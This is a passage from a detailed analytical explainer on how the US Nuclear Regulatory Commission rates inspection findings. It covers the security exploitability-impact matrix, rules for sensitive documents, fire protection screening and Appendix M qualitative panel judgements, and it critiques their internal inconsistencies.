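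The NRC does not explain the missing colour. Its performance indicator for security has no Yellow or Red threshold because, the NRC says, it had no risk basis for tying a given level of decline to a mandatory shutdown. The same reasoning may lie behind the matrix, but it would not explain why the matrix has a Yellow box.

Luck still affects the impact rating. An inadequate vehicle search is low impact if the vehicle carried no contraband and high impact if contraband got in, so the same search can be Green or Yellow.

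### The averaging rule

When several exploitability criteria apply, the inspector averages their levels and rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up. The NRC's firearm example, which is the same in the draft and final rules, shows how much this matters.

A security officer misses a firearm in a contractor's vehicle. An employee escorts the contractor at all times inside the protected area but does not know about the gun. Contraband has entered, so the impact is high. The error involved someone without unescorted access, which is Level III, but it was not readily observable, predictable or repeatable, which is Level I. The average is (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2, so the finding is White. It would have been Yellow if the inspector had counted only the Level III criterion, because the Level I criterion lowers the average.

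The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026) defends averaging as more realistic, because facts that make a fault harder to exploit can offset facts that make it easier. A hidden fault is usually less dangerous than an obvious one, but averaging is a poor way to combine these facts. If an attacker must both discover a fault and be able to use it, the harder step limits the danger, so the average overstates it. The average understates the danger when either of two features would be enough for the attacker, because the easier one is then what matters.

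In the firearm case, the answer depends on whether the driver had forgotten the gun or hidden it. If the driver had forgotten it, it is reassuring that nobody could have predicted the failed search. But a driver who had hidden the gun would already know it was inside, so it would not matter whether anyone else could have noticed. The NRC's example does not distinguish between the two cases.

The number of criteria the inspector counts also affects the result. For a high-impact fault:

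| Levels counted | Average | Rounded level | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | 3 | III | Yellow |
| III and II | 2.5 | III | Yellow |
| III, II and II | 2.33 | II | White |
| III and I | 2 | II | White |
| III, I and I | 1.67 | II | White |
| I | 1 | I | Green |

The third row is the strangest, because a fact that isn't reassuring lowers the rating. Suppose a fault affects a single point of vulnerability (Level III) and has lasted six months (Level II), which makes it Yellow. If the inspector then establishes that anyone with access to the site could have identified it, which is also Level II, the finding drops to White.

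An inspector could avoid this by always counting every criterion that could apply. The NRC does not do so consistently in its own examples. In one, about guards who worked for 60 days without completing their training, it counts only the duration. A licensee that wants a lower colour therefore has a reason to argue for counting more criteria at the lower levels.

If a fault meets any criterion at Level III, averaging normally leaves it at Level II or above. This is because a fault is either a one-off error or programmatic, so it can normally fall under no more than three of the four criteria. A high-impact fault with any Level III feature is therefore normally at least White. At medium impact, however, a drop from Level III to Level II turns a White finding Green.

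The NRC could have used the highest level for exploitability, as it does for impact. It explains that the impact levels are cumulative, so anything with a high impact also has a medium one. Each exploitability criterion is cumulative in the same way, but the four criteria are separate from one another. Using the highest level would make some well-hidden faults look too serious, and a new fact could lower the colour only by correcting an earlier one.

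One of the final examples contains a mistake that could confuse inspectors. It describes a cybersecurity fault that lasted between 30 days and a year, then lists the duration as over a year but still rates it Level II. If the impact is high, the first duration results in a White finding and the second in a Yellow one.

### The trial on past findings

Before proposing the method, the staff applied it to 35 findings, which included those from 2024 that they had rated with the two tools they wanted to replace and some from 2020 to 2023. The new colour matched the old one in 33 cases. This suggests that the new method would change few ratings, but it is weak evidence that the colours are right, because the staff were replacing the old tools for being subjective. The proposal reports no trial in which several inspectors rated the same finding separately, which would have tested consistency directly.

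The two mismatches involved plants where the backup power for security equipment had been out of order for over a year, and maintenance records showed it. One plant lost its outside power, which left the security systems without electricity for several hours, and the NRC rated the finding Yellow. At the other plant, an inspector found the fault before any power loss, and the finding was Green. The new method rates both findings White because it doesn't account for whether the plant lost outside power.

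This is an improvement, since the two licensees had made the same mistake. But it seems inconsistent with the rule for vehicle searches, where the finding's colour still depends on whether contraband happened to be present.

### Time limits for sensitive documents

The NRC uses fixed time limits where it can. It classes some documents about plants' defences as Safeguards Information, and plant staff sometimes leave them unsecured. The NRC used to rate these lapses by qualitative considerations and management discretion, and it acknowledges that the results were neither consistent nor repeatable. In January 2010 it introduced a decision tree.

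The inspector first checks whether the document would help an attacker significantly, as a security plan would. If not, the deficiency is minor. If staff left the document inside the protected area, the finding is Green however long it was there, because everyone with unescorted access has passed a background check. Elsewhere, the colour of a finding about a paper document or an unencrypted device depends on access, visibility and time:

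| Where the document was | In plain view | Out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| On the owner's land or in a controlled area, with limited access | White after 14 days | White after 30 days |
| In the same places without limited access, or elsewhere with it | White after 1 hour | White after 96 hours |
| Anywhere else | White | White |

"Limited access" requires locks or similar controls, a known group of users, and records of who entered. Suppose an engineer leaves a security plan on a desk for ten days in an office on the owner's land. The finding is Green if the office meets all three conditions, but White if there are no entry records.

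Other branches work the same way, and no branch of the tree leads to a finding above White. Leaving an encrypted device outside the protected area becomes a White finding at 30 days. For files on an ordinary computer network, the finding is Green only if the licensee discovered them within seven days and began removing them within 24 hours of discovery. For a document in transit, the finding is Green if the document was traceable or had at least one wrapping, and White otherwise.

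Two inspectors who agree on these facts must assign the same colour, whereas under the general matrix they could assign different ones. Some judgement remains, for example over whether a document would "significantly aid" an attacker. The limits are also partly arbitrary. The NRC explains why a document on a desk should have a shorter time limit than one in a drawer, but not why the limits should be one hour and 96 hours. Still, a limit can make ratings repeatable even if a somewhat different number would have worked equally well.

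The tree also gives a finding the same colour whether or not an unauthorised person reads the document, because the licensee does not necessarily control that. The NRC deals with any disclosure separately through enforcement.

A similar rule covers missing nuclear material. If the licensee finds it in an approved storage place within seven days, the finding is Green. The finding is White if the search takes longer or the material turns up somewhere else, and Yellow if further searching is unlikely to succeed. A finding involving less than one gram is Green unless the material is fuel. The NRC does justify the seven-day limit, on the grounds that it allows a reasonable search and that longer searches have typically taken months.

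However, the two documents differ on the details. The rating rules start the seven days when the licensee identifies that the material is missing, while the technical basis starts them when the licensee is able to search. The technical basis also counts material as lost if it is found outside an approved place, which would suggest Yellow instead of White.

### Cox's case against risk matrices

Companies and governments use tables like the NRC's, known as risk matrices, to rank all kinds of risks. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox analyzed them mathematically and found that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and sometimes give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

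The NRC's matrix can produce this second kind of error. For illustration, assume that both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided into thirds, and that risk is their product. A fault with exploitability of 0.35 and impact of 0.70 falls in Level II and high, so it is White, with a risk of about 0.25. A fault that scores 0.65 on both falls in Level II and medium, so it is Green, even though its risk is higher, at about 0.42.

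Cox found that such errors are worst when likelihood and severity move in opposite directions, and that a matrix can then do worse than chance. Security faults may well follow this pattern. A licensee is likely to fix a serious weakness quickly if it is easy to see, so those that remain will tend to be hidden.

Cox also set out rules for a sound matrix, one of which is that a small increase in risk should not move a rating from the lowest colour to the highest without passing through the middle. The NRC's matrix breaks this rule at one corner, where the Green box for medium impact and Level II touches the Yellow box for high impact and Level III. A fault near that corner can skip White if new evidence slightly raises both its impact and its level.

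Among the replies that try to repair matrices, *Improving Risk Matrices* (Levine 2012) recommends logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the quantity by a constant factor. The NRC's colours fit that design surprisingly well, although its scales have no units. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, and we add the two levels, a total of four or less is Green, five is White and six is Yellow. This pattern would make sense if every step on both scales meant, say, a tenfold increase, but a fault that has lasted 13 months is not ten times as easy to exploit as one that has lasted 11.

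In *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices*, Duijm (2015) accepted many of the weaknesses and suggested ways to improve the design, such as using continuous scales instead of boxes. Ball and Watt (2013) were more pessimistic. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, they found that people gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, even after lengthy reflection. They studied hazards from public leisure activities, and the NRC gives its inspectors much more specific criteria, so its ratings should vary less. The dispute over the unlocked door shows that trained staff can still disagree when the criteria are vague.

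Cox's point about poor resolution is less of a problem for the NRC, which needs to know whether to send more inspectors but does not have to rank every fault against every other. Six Green boxes are acceptable if nothing in them warrants extra inspection. Unclear inputs are a more serious problem, because the choice between "moderate" and "significant" impact can change the colour and the NRC's examples cannot cover every fault.

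### Why separate faults do not add up

The NRC forbids inspectors from combining several deficiencies into one with a higher colour. If a single deficiency has several examples, the worst one sets the colour. The staff considered giving repeated problems more weight but decided that adding up faults of low significance would be inappropriate. Repetition can still show that a problem is programmatic, which may raise its level.

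The ban stops a long list of trivial errors from adding up to a Yellow finding, and it ties each colour to one identifiable mistake. It also matches the NRC's practice for equipment, where analysts assume that everything unrelated to the deficiency is in its normal state.

That assumption is more dangerous in security. Independent equipment failures coincide only by chance, but an attacker can look for a place or time where several weaknesses coincide. Suppose a plant has unrelated faults in detection, guard training and communications. Each fault could be rated Green because the other two layers would probably stop an intruder, even though no layer is working properly. Separate ratings therefore cannot show whether the layers are sound together, as defence in depth requires.

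One NRC rule partly makes up for this. When an opening could let someone into the protected area undetected, the inspector counts the barriers and alarm systems that remain between the opening and a complete target set. The finding is Yellow if none remain, White if one does, and Green if two or more do. It is also Green if the opening results from unplanned work and lasts less than seven days. The inspector counts an alarm only if it works and the licensee maintains it, so a fault in another layer can raise the colour. The NRC could extend this approach to the general matrix by having inspectors check the actual condition of the layers they rely on, without adding up colours.

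### Mock attacks, cybersecurity and construction

In a force-on-force exercise, a mock adversary team attacks a plant while its guards defend it. The NRC inspects these exercises every three years and rates the licensee's performance using Part II of Appendix E, the *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026. The NRC's *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2021) describes Part II as covering marginal performance and outright failure. Faults that inspectors notice during an exercise but that don't affect its outcome are rated under Part I.

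The exercise rules may soon change. In 2026 the NRC's staff proposed a new way to characterise exercise outcomes and a larger role for licensees in developing scenarios. These proposals are part of wider changes to security inspection that the Commission approved in April. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* condemns the changes as a return to the level of oversight before the attacks of 2001.

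Part IV, the NRC's *Cybersecurity Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), took effect on 18 May. The NRC outlines its logic in the technical basis. A weakness is Green if nobody could exploit it, or if the plant could detect an attack and deal with it effectively. An actual attack that has harmed an important function skips this screening. The next step depends on the function:

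- For reactor safety, the rating rises with the difficulty of keeping the reactor safe, so a weakness affecting several important systems rates higher than one affecting a single system.
- For physical security, the inspector uses the exploitability and impact matrix.
- For emergency preparedness, the finding is Green unless an actual attack disabled a planning-standard function during an exercise or a real emergency. In that case the inspector turns to Appendix B.

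The emergency preparedness rule conflicts with the reasoning in Appendix B. A finding is Yellow if bad maintenance leaves a plant unable to notify the authorities, even if nobody needed the equipment, but a cybersecurity fault that would let an attacker disable the same equipment is Green until someone does so. The NRC argues that the licensee was able to correct the cybersecurity fault before it caused harm, but the same is true of most faults in emergency plans.

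Part III uses points to rate findings about fitness-for-duty programmes at reactors under construction. The NRC sorts the requirements into three tiers and assigns the most points to the most important tier. A finding gets more points if the fault was associated with work on equipment that matters to safety or security, or if it let an unfit worker do such work. An unfinished reactor cannot release radiation, so the rating reflects defects that might cause trouble once the reactor runs.

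### What stays secret

The NRC publishes far more about its security rating rules than about the findings. It removed the sensitive-information markings from Part I in September 2018 and from the technical basis in January 2022, after reviews of both. It now also publishes text from the force-on-force and cybersecurity procedures on its website.

The NRC stopped publishing the details of individual security findings in 2004. Its public letters generally indicate whether a finding was Green or greater-than-Green, without describing the weakness. The 2025 proposal discusses four past findings and gives their colours, but does not name the plants.

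The exploitability scale runs from Level I, for a fault that outsiders cannot observe, to Level III, for one that anyone could identify from public information. Describing an uncorrected weakness publicly would move it up this scale by making it easier to exploit, which is the reason for secrecy. That reason is weaker once the licensee has corrected the fault, though a description might still reveal how the plant is defended or suggest where to look at similar plants.

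Secrecy also makes the ratings hard to check. In the firearm example, the colour depends on whether the inspector counts a Level I criterion, but outsiders cannot see which criteria an inspector counted for a real finding. Only the NRC and the licensee can tell whether averaging turned a Yellow into a White.

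## Fire protection findings: qualitative screening before calculation

To calculate the risk from a fault in fire protection, an analyst has to work out what could catch fire in a room, how fiercely it would burn and which cables the fire would reach. Inspectors therefore start with written questions that screen out some faults, and analysts calculate the risk only for the rest.

The rules are in Appendix F to the manual chapter, the NRC's *Fire Protection Significance Determination Process* (2026). The current version took effect on 18 May 2026 and covers reactors at full power.

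### Eight categories and their questions

The inspector assigns the fault to one of eight categories and answers only that category's questions. The categories follow the three layers of defence in depth against fire: preventing fires, detecting and extinguishing them quickly, and protecting the equipment that would shut the reactor down safely if a fire kept burning ("shutdown equipment" in the table).

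| Category | The fault is Minor if | The finding is Green if |
|---|---|---|
| Fire prevention (combustibles, welding, fire watches) | It could not affect the plant's shutdown strategy by making a fire likelier, larger or slower to detect | The area has adequate automatic detection and suppression |
| Fixed systems (detectors, sprinklers, gas) | The system can still protect shutdown equipment | No such exit |
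| Fire water supply | Enough water remains for shutdown equipment at the most demanding location | No such exit |
| Fire confinement (walls, doors, seals, dampers) | The barrier would still hold, or the fault is in a door and no shutdown equipment is in the areas affected | A spreading fire would damage nothing more that matters, automatic suppression is on either side, a door closes but does not latch and protects no gas system, or the extra equipment is too far away |
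| Manual firefighting (hoses, extinguishers, plans) | It concerns an ordinary extinguisher, would not delay the fire brigade, or has a ready substitute such as a fixed system or another hose | No such exit |
| Cable and component protection (fire wraps, heat shields) | No such exit | The area has automatic detection and suppression, or has automatic detection and a wrap that would last until people put the fire out |
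| Safe shutdown after a fire (procedures, circuits, operator actions) | Flashlights can replace failed emergency lights, or the fault affects only equipment that the shutdown strategy does not require | The plant can still reach hot shutdown or another safe and stable state |
| Main control room fires | No such exit | The components at risk are far enough apart, or the fault lasted an hour or less |

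The control room questions apply only if the room has no equipment of 440 volts or more.

### Low and high degradation

Before answering these questions, the inspector rates the damaged feature's condition as low or high degradation. A low rating makes the fault Minor and ends the process. The NRC's *Degradation Rating Guidance* (2026) gives criteria for five of the eight categories, leaving out water supply, manual firefighting and the control room. These are some of them:

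| Feature | Low degradation | High degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Fire door | Gap of up to 3/8 inch | Broken latch, door propped open, or holes wider than 1/8 inch |
| Silicone foam seal | Under 10% of the required depth missing | Over 10% missing, or a crack at least halfway through |
| Sprinklers | Under 10% of heads out, a working head within 10 feet of the combustibles, and a system broadly up to code | 10% or more out, or no working head within 10 feet |
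| Smoke and heat detectors | Under 10% faulty, with a working one near the combustibles | Over 10% faulty, or alarms disabled |
| Damper | Still closes completely | Does not close completely |
| Fire watch for welding | Carries no extinguisher, but a suitable one is within 30 feet | Absent, or leaves less than half an hour after the work ends |
| Shutdown procedures | Small errors that experienced operators would make up for | Tools missing from the place the procedure gives |

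The examples in the criteria leave gaps. Degradation is low if a system reaches a 6 percent concentration of Halon, a fire-suppressing gas, when the licensee promised 7 percent. It is high if the system cannot reach 5 percent. No example covers a system that reaches 5.5 percent, so the inspector has to apply the general test of whether the feature could still be expected to do its job.

Inspectors may also rate a fault high when the criteria suggest low. For example, a small hole in the wall of a room protected by a gas fire-suppression system is normally rated low. But if the hole leads to the control room, the gas might force the operators to leave, so the fault should be rated high. The guidance has no similar provision for lowering a rating.

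### Where the numbers begin

The percentages and inches above describe the condition of the equipment. The first risk figure comes after the last screening question, and the licensee supplies it. If the plant has its own fire risk model, and the model estimates that core-damage frequency rises by less than one in a million per year, the finding can be Green. The licensee must show how it modelled the fault, and a senior reactor analyst, one of the NRC's risk specialists, must accept the result first.

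Otherwise the NRC begins its own calculation, known as Phase 2:

rise ≈ duration × sum over all fires of (ignition frequency × adjustment × severity × non-suppression × core damage)

Duration is the fraction of a year that the fault lasted, capped at one. For each fire that the fault makes possible, the analyst multiplies the fire's yearly frequency by any adjustment to that frequency and by the probabilities that the fire burns fiercely enough to do damage, that nobody puts it out in time, and that the damage leads to core damage.

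In Phase 2, the analyst starts with cautious values and replaces them with more realistic ones, checking the total at six points. If the total falls below one in a million, the finding is Green and the work stops. Phase 2 cannot rate a finding White, Yellow or Red, so any other finding goes to Phase 3, a detailed evaluation that sets the colour.

The analyst still has to use some judgement after this point, for instance to rate the likelihood of a welding fire as low, medium or high. The table that tells analysts which kinds of fire to include has no row for water supply, manual firefighting or control room faults, although all three can reach the calculation. The NRC recommends asking a risk analyst for guidance on control room fires.

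### A fire door with a broken latch

Suppose an inspector finds that a fire door's latch has been broken for 30 days because of poor maintenance. The door still swings shut. It separates a switchgear room, full of electrical cabinets, from a room that holds only cables. Neither room has automatic suppression. The cables that the plant would rely on to shut down after a switchgear fire run just beyond the door.

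1. The category is fire confinement. A broken latch is high degradation, so the fault is not Minor at this step.
2. The door might not hold back a fire, and there is shutdown equipment in the affected areas. The fault is therefore more than minor.
3. A spreading fire would damage cables that matter, and no automatic system would stop it. The first two routes to Green are closed.
4. The door still closes, and it does not protect a room with a gas system. The finding is Green.

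Now suppose the door's closer is also broken, so the door stands ajar. The question about latches no longer applies. The cables are close enough for the fire to reach them, which rules out the last way to screen the finding as Green. If the plant has no fire risk model, the finding goes to Phase 2.

The NRC's general frequencies are 2 × 10⁻² fires a year for a switchgear room and 2 × 10⁻³ for a room containing only cables. The analyst adds them because a fire in either room could spread to the other. Thirty days is 0.082 of a year. Every other factor starts at 1. That includes the probability of core damage, because the broken door was supposed to protect the shutdown cables. The first estimate is 0.082 × 0.022, or about 1.8 × 10⁻³. That is 18 times the threshold for Red, but it is so high because the analyst does not yet know enough to lower the other factors.

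For illustration, suppose a closer look leaves ten cabinets that could start a damaging fire, each with a fire frequency of about 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year. One fire in five would be fierce enough to do damage, people would fail to put out one in five of those in time, and half of the remaining fires would lead to core damage. The rise in core damage frequency is about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is Green. If the door had stood ajar for 60 days, the rise would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ and the finding would go to Phase 3.

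If only the latch had been broken, the duration would not have mattered, whether it was 60 days or a year. The NRC says it considers duration "at all stages of the analysis", but duration appears in only one screening question, which is about the control room.

### Fire brigades

Plants have their own fire brigades, and the NRC does not use Appendix F to assess findings about a brigade's performance. It removed the questions about brigades from the appendix in the 2018 revision. The manual firefighting category covers only what the brigade uses, such as hoses and written plans.

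The calculation includes firefighting by people, but it takes the probability of failure from records of past fires, grouped by type, such as oil fires and electrical fires. Those records give an industry average, and there is no obvious way to use them to work out how much worse a brigade becomes when its members have missed training or arrived late for a drill.

Fire brigade findings go to Appendix A, the method for equipment faults at power. Under that appendix, the NRC's *The Significance Determination Process for Findings At-Power* (2020), a finding is Green if the inspector does not expect it to lead to additional fire growth. Otherwise, managers judge it under Appendix M. For example, if a brigade reaches a drill late because its breathing equipment was in the wrong place, the inspector has to decide whether a real fire would have grown in the meantime. If it would have, managers judge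 the finding without a calculation.

The boundary between equipment and performance is not entirely clear. In the NRC's *Technical Basis Fire Protection Significance Determination Process* (2026), a fire plan error that could impair the brigade's response belongs in Appendix A. But under the questions in Appendix F, the inspector continues through the firefighting category, where the same error is Minor if the area has a suitable fixed suppression system.

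### What a screen has to guarantee

A screen should err towards more analysis, because sending a harmless fault on to a calculation takes only some of an analyst's time, while screening out a serious one ends the inquiry and the mistake may never be discovered. A route to Green is safe only if a full calculation would put every fault that fits its wording at very low risk. The NRC sets itself a looser aim, to "minimize the potential for false-negative findings, while avoiding undue conservatism".

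Phase 2 comes close to the stricter standard. The analyst starts unknown probabilities at 1 and lowers them only with evidence, so a finding stays in the process when evidence is missing. The general fire frequencies are mostly cautious too, though the studies behind them differed by up to a factor of four.

The screening questions do not have this protection, and the NRC derives numbers for only three of them, all about the control room. The simplest is the one-hour rule. A fire starts in the main control board about 0.005 times a year. Even if every such fire damaged the core, a fault would have to last 1.8 hours to add one in a million to the year's risk, and the NRC rounds this down to one hour. The margin is thin, because using Appendix F's general frequency of 0.01 for the whole control room, a one-hour fault would add about 1.1 in a million.

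The distance rule is derived similarly. With the same fire frequency, no more than one fire in 5,000 may be both severe enough to cause damage and left burning long enough to do so. According to the NRC's data, the proportion is that low only if the wiring has passed a fire test and the components are at least 2.5 metres apart.

For the other questions, the NRC gives engineering arguments. Several routes to Green rely on the claim that automatic suppression works quickly and reliably, though by the NRC's figures ordinary sprinklers fail about 2 percent of the time. In a switchgear room with 0.02 fires a year, that leaves 4 × 10⁻⁴ fires a year that the sprinklers don't control. For Green to be the right rating for a fault that lasted all year, no more than one in 400 of those fires could lead to core damage. The inspector doesn't have to check this, though it may usually be true because many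 fires are small and the fire brigade would put out others.

One screening question in Appendix F conflicts with the NRC's own justification for it. Under this question, a damaged fire wrap, the insulation around a cable, is Green if the area has automatic detection and suppression. According to the NRC's technical basis, this is safe for "low to moderate" damage, but highly degraded wraps need further evaluation. The NRC abolished the moderate rating in 2018, and low-rated faults are now classed as Minor before the inspector reaches this question. The question therefore applies only to highly degraded wraps, and an inspector who follows Appendix F to the letter could give a Green rating to a wrap that no longer works at all.

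The rule about suppression beside a damaged barrier has a similar problem. Its justification concerns water systems, but the question covers any adequate automatic system. A gas system needs a sealed room, so the damaged barrier may stop it from working. The inspector can avoid the error by judging such a system inadequate, but the question does not define "adequate".

The NRC also analyses unrelated findings separately. A three-hour fire wrap that would now last only one hour is rated Green if the room has automatic detection and the fire brigade could put the fire out within that hour. Inspectors should consider the brigade's response time, which helps if they already know it is slow. If nobody knows, the wrap can be rated as if the brigade were sound when both are weak.

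The NRC expanded the screening questions in 2013 after reviewing archived findings and fire data, and it drew the examples of degradation from inspectors, researchers and the plants. Its justification for the questions does not include an error rate. The NRC could estimate one by running the full calculation on a random sample of the findings the questions had screened out.

### What changed in April 2026

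The NRC issued the current rules on 30 April. A fault that has passed the separate test for minor issues and has a low degradation rating is now Minor instead of Green. The questions also lead to Minor in many cases. The NRC also added examples of low degradation from its old list of minor issues.

These changes do not change the calculation. The NRC's *Inspection Manual Change Notice ADVANCE SDP* (2026) lists new versions of Appendix F, its worksheets and its degradation guidance, but not of the six attachments that analysts use for detailed fire estimates. This supports the NRC's position that the revision does not affect ratings above Green.

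However, mistakenly screening out a serious fault now does more harm, because the NRC leaves faults rated Minor out of its search for patterns but still includes those rated Green.

Wrong screening results have also become harder to overrule. In the 2020 edition of Appendix A, the NRC let inspectors and analysts who disagreed with a result use other risk tools to challenge it. Now they need a director's approval, whether they want to screen a finding out or send it for more analysis. A rule that erred on the side of safety would make it easier to ask for more analysis.

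### Operator training and extensive damage

For two other subjects, the NRC uses lookup rules with no calculation at the end. Appendix I covers requalification, the continuing training and testing of licensed reactor operators. The 2011 edition, the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process (SDP)*, has the inspector follow a flowchart. The NRC reasons that exam results indicate how operators would perform in the plant, much as routine tests of a pump indicate whether it would start. The method rates problems with the training programme. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025) explains that the method does not cover actual operator errors.

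Appendix L covers plans for responding to the loss of a large area of the plant to explosions or fire. The NRC began to require these plans after the attacks of September 2001. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Extensive Damage Mitigation Guidelines Significance Determination Process* (2021), licensees need strategies to keep or restore cooling of the core and the spent fuel pool, and to protect the containment.

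The main threshold in Appendix L is a time limit. In the 2021 edition, the NRC calls an unavailable strategy "unrecoverable" if staff could not reasonably fix or work around the problem in time for the strategy to achieve its objective. An industry guide, NEI 06-12, sets the time allowed. If a portable pump has the wrong hose coupling, for example, the inspector compares the time needed to find and fit the right one with the time in the guide. This comparison does not depend on how likely such an explosion or fire is. The inspector also looks at which of three areas the fault affects: firefighting, protecting fuel in the reactor, or protecting fuel in the storage pool.

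## Appendix M: judgement against listed attributes when other methods fail

NRC staff use Appendix M when none of the agency's flowcharts, dose thresholds or risk models suits a finding. They first make a rough estimate to rule out some of the colours. Managers then weigh a list of factors, such as how long the fault lasted and how many layers of protection it weakened, and choose one of the remaining colours.

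In 2002, the NRC's executive director set up a group to review the significance process, partly because of a formal staff dissent and an audit by the agency's Inspector General. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria*, the reviews showed that the agency needed another method for rating findings whose risk its tools could not easily estimate. Until then, such findings had gone to managers. The NRC issued that method as Appendix M on 22 December 2006 and revised it in April 2012, January 2019, October 2024 and April 2026.

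### When staff may use it

Under the October 2024 edition of the NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria*, staff can use Appendix M when another appendix directs them to it, as happens with some fire brigade findings. They can also use it when they decide that no other appendix fits the circumstances, for example because the available information is too limited for a reliable and efficient evaluation.

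If the staff make that decision themselves, a planning panel of managers must agree. Under the NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026), the panel meets after the review board and before anyone proposes a preliminary colour. It sets the scope, schedule and method, names the people who will do the work, and confirms that the issue is more than minor. A later panel decides the colour. The staff do not need a planning panel when another appendix directs them to Appendix M, because the NRC has already decided that the method suits those findings.

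Staff may not use Appendix M because the colour from another method looks too high or too low. They must keep that colour and ask for a deviation from the Action Matrix, which changes the NRC's response to the plant. This is a good rule because it keeps the colours comparable and makes exceptions visible, since the executive director has to approve every deviation.

The rule is hard to enforce, though, because deciding whether a method is "compatible" with a finding takes judgement, and an analyst may already have a rough idea of what the usual method would give before the planning panel meets. Compliance would be easier to check if staff had to write down any such estimate before asking for Appendix M.

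### The initial estimate

The analyst first makes a quick evaluation using reasonably cautious assumptions, such as that staff would have little or no success repairing the fault during an accident. The evaluation can use a simplified version of the usual risk model, but it does not have to involve numbers. For emergency preparedness and radiation protection, the analyst can compare the fault with similar ones that the relevant appendix does cover. If the result is Green, the process ends there.

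The NRC says this step is meant to exclude any colours that the finding could not reasonably be. But a cautious estimate can exclude only colours more serious than its own result. If a fault would be Yellow on pessimistic assumptions, it is not Red, but it could still be White or Green. To exclude Green, the analyst also needs an estimate on favourable assumptions. The NRC asks for something close to this, a test of how the result changes when the main assumptions change, but only where practical. The analyst must also list any gaps in the information behind those assumptions.

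The NRC warns that in a complex system, an assumption that seems cautious may not give the worst result. For example, assuming that a pump fails at once looks pessimistic, but a pump that starts and fails an hour later could be worse if operators have turned off the backup by then. The NRC also warns managers not to treat a deliberately pessimistic estimate as a neutral starting point.

### Seven attributes without weights

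If the finding could be above Green, the staff assess it against seven attributes:

| Attribute | What the staff consider | Usual effect on the colour |
|---|---|---|
| Defence in depth | Whether the fault weakened the plant's layers of protection | Higher if it did |
| Safety margin | Whether equipment kept enough spare capacity to meet its standards and safety analysis | Lower if it did |
| Extent of condition | Whether the fault could affect other equipment | Higher if it could |
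| Degree of degradation | How badly the fault weakened the equipment or programme | Higher for worse damage |
| Exposure time | How long the fault went uncorrected | Higher for longer periods |
| Recovery actions | Whether established procedures could have restored the function or limited the harm | Lower if they could |
| Additional attributes | Anything else with a clear link to safety significance | Either way |

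The last row could cover almost any consideration, so the NRC tells staff to ask whether other decision-makers would likely raise the same one.

Defence in depth has by far the longest guidance. The staff consider whether the plant kept:

- a reasonable balance between preventing accidents, protecting the core, containing radioactive material and planning for emergencies
- equipment that could do its job without leaning too heavily on procedures or temporary measures
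- redundant, independent and diverse systems
- protection against a single cause that disables several components
- several barriers around the radioactive material
- protection against human error
- the intent of its design criteria

The NRC took this list from Regulatory Guide 1.174, its guidance on whether to accept permanent changes to the technical basis of a plant's licence. A panel rating a finding instead has to decide how serious a past fault was, and knowing that the fault compromised redundancy, for example, is not enough to choose between White and Yellow. The NRC partly allows for this difference by telling staff to ignore points that matter only for licensing and not to assume failures beyond the fault itself.

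The attributes have no weights, and no formula combines them. The inspectors, risk analysts and engineers who worked on the finding discuss the evidence. If they propose a colour above Green, they complete a form with a box for each attribute and a line at the bottom for the colour.

### A hypothetical flood

Suppose inspectors find that seals have been missing for three years where electrical conduits pass through a plant's outer wall. A severe flood would pour through the gaps and disable both backup power systems. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that such a flood would certainly cause core damage with the seals missing and would cause none with them in place. The rise in core-damage frequency then equals the frequency of such a flood.

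Specialists put that frequency between once in 500,000 years and once in 20,000 years. The rise is therefore between 2 × 10⁻⁶ (White) and 5 × 10⁻⁵ (Yellow), which rules out Green and Red.

Most of the attributes then point upward:

- **Defence in depth:** one cause would disable both power systems.
- **Safety margin:** the plant could no longer withstand the flood in its safety analysis.
- **Extent of condition:** seals are missing in two buildings.
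- **Degree of degradation:** the seals are absent, not just worn.
- **Exposure time:** the fault lasted three years.
- **Recovery actions:** forecasts would give three days' warning, and the plant has a procedure for putting up temporary barriers.

The tally of five attributes against the licensee and one in its favour is misleading. The estimate already assumes that the seals were missing all year and that both power systems would fail, so counting those facts again exaggerates the danger. The temporary barriers could prevent the accident. If they would work in nine floods out of ten, the range drops to between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is Green to White.

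The colour therefore depends mostly on how much the panel trusts the barriers. The NRC's guidance says only that established recovery actions should be "appropriately considered". One panel could reasonably choose White, which would place the plant in Column 2 of the Action Matrix, and another could choose Yellow, which would place it in Column 3.

### How the panel decides

A Significance and Enforcement Review Panel has four voting members: managers from the office responsible for the finding, the Division of Reactor Oversight, the headquarters division with the relevant expertise, and the Office of Enforcement. Every member must at least generally accept the result, but the NRC does not require unanimity. The manager from the Division of Reactor Oversight also decides whether the panel has reached consensus.

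If the members have not agreed, they write one-page statements of their positions and meet again, typically within two weeks. If they still disagree, the dispute goes to their deputy office directors and the deputy regional administrator, and then to the heads of those offices.

The panel can also leave the colour open temporarily. If the staff lack information, and their assumptions could move the colour across more than one threshold, the preliminary rating should be "greater-than-Green". The letter to the licensee must include a description of the information that would help. This is better than Appendix M when the licensee can supply the missing facts, such as test results for a damaged valve. It helps less with a rare flood, because the licensee probably doesn't know its frequency either.

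A licensee has 40 days to respond to a preliminary rating. If the NRC rejects arguments the licensee made at the conference, it must explain why in its final letter. A licensee that declines to respond gives up its right to appeal.

### Floods, portable pumps and the wrong packages

In its technical basis, the NRC describes three kinds of findings that it has rated with Appendix M. The descriptions show what leads the NRC to use the method, but they do not name the plants, give the colours or record the licensees' objections.

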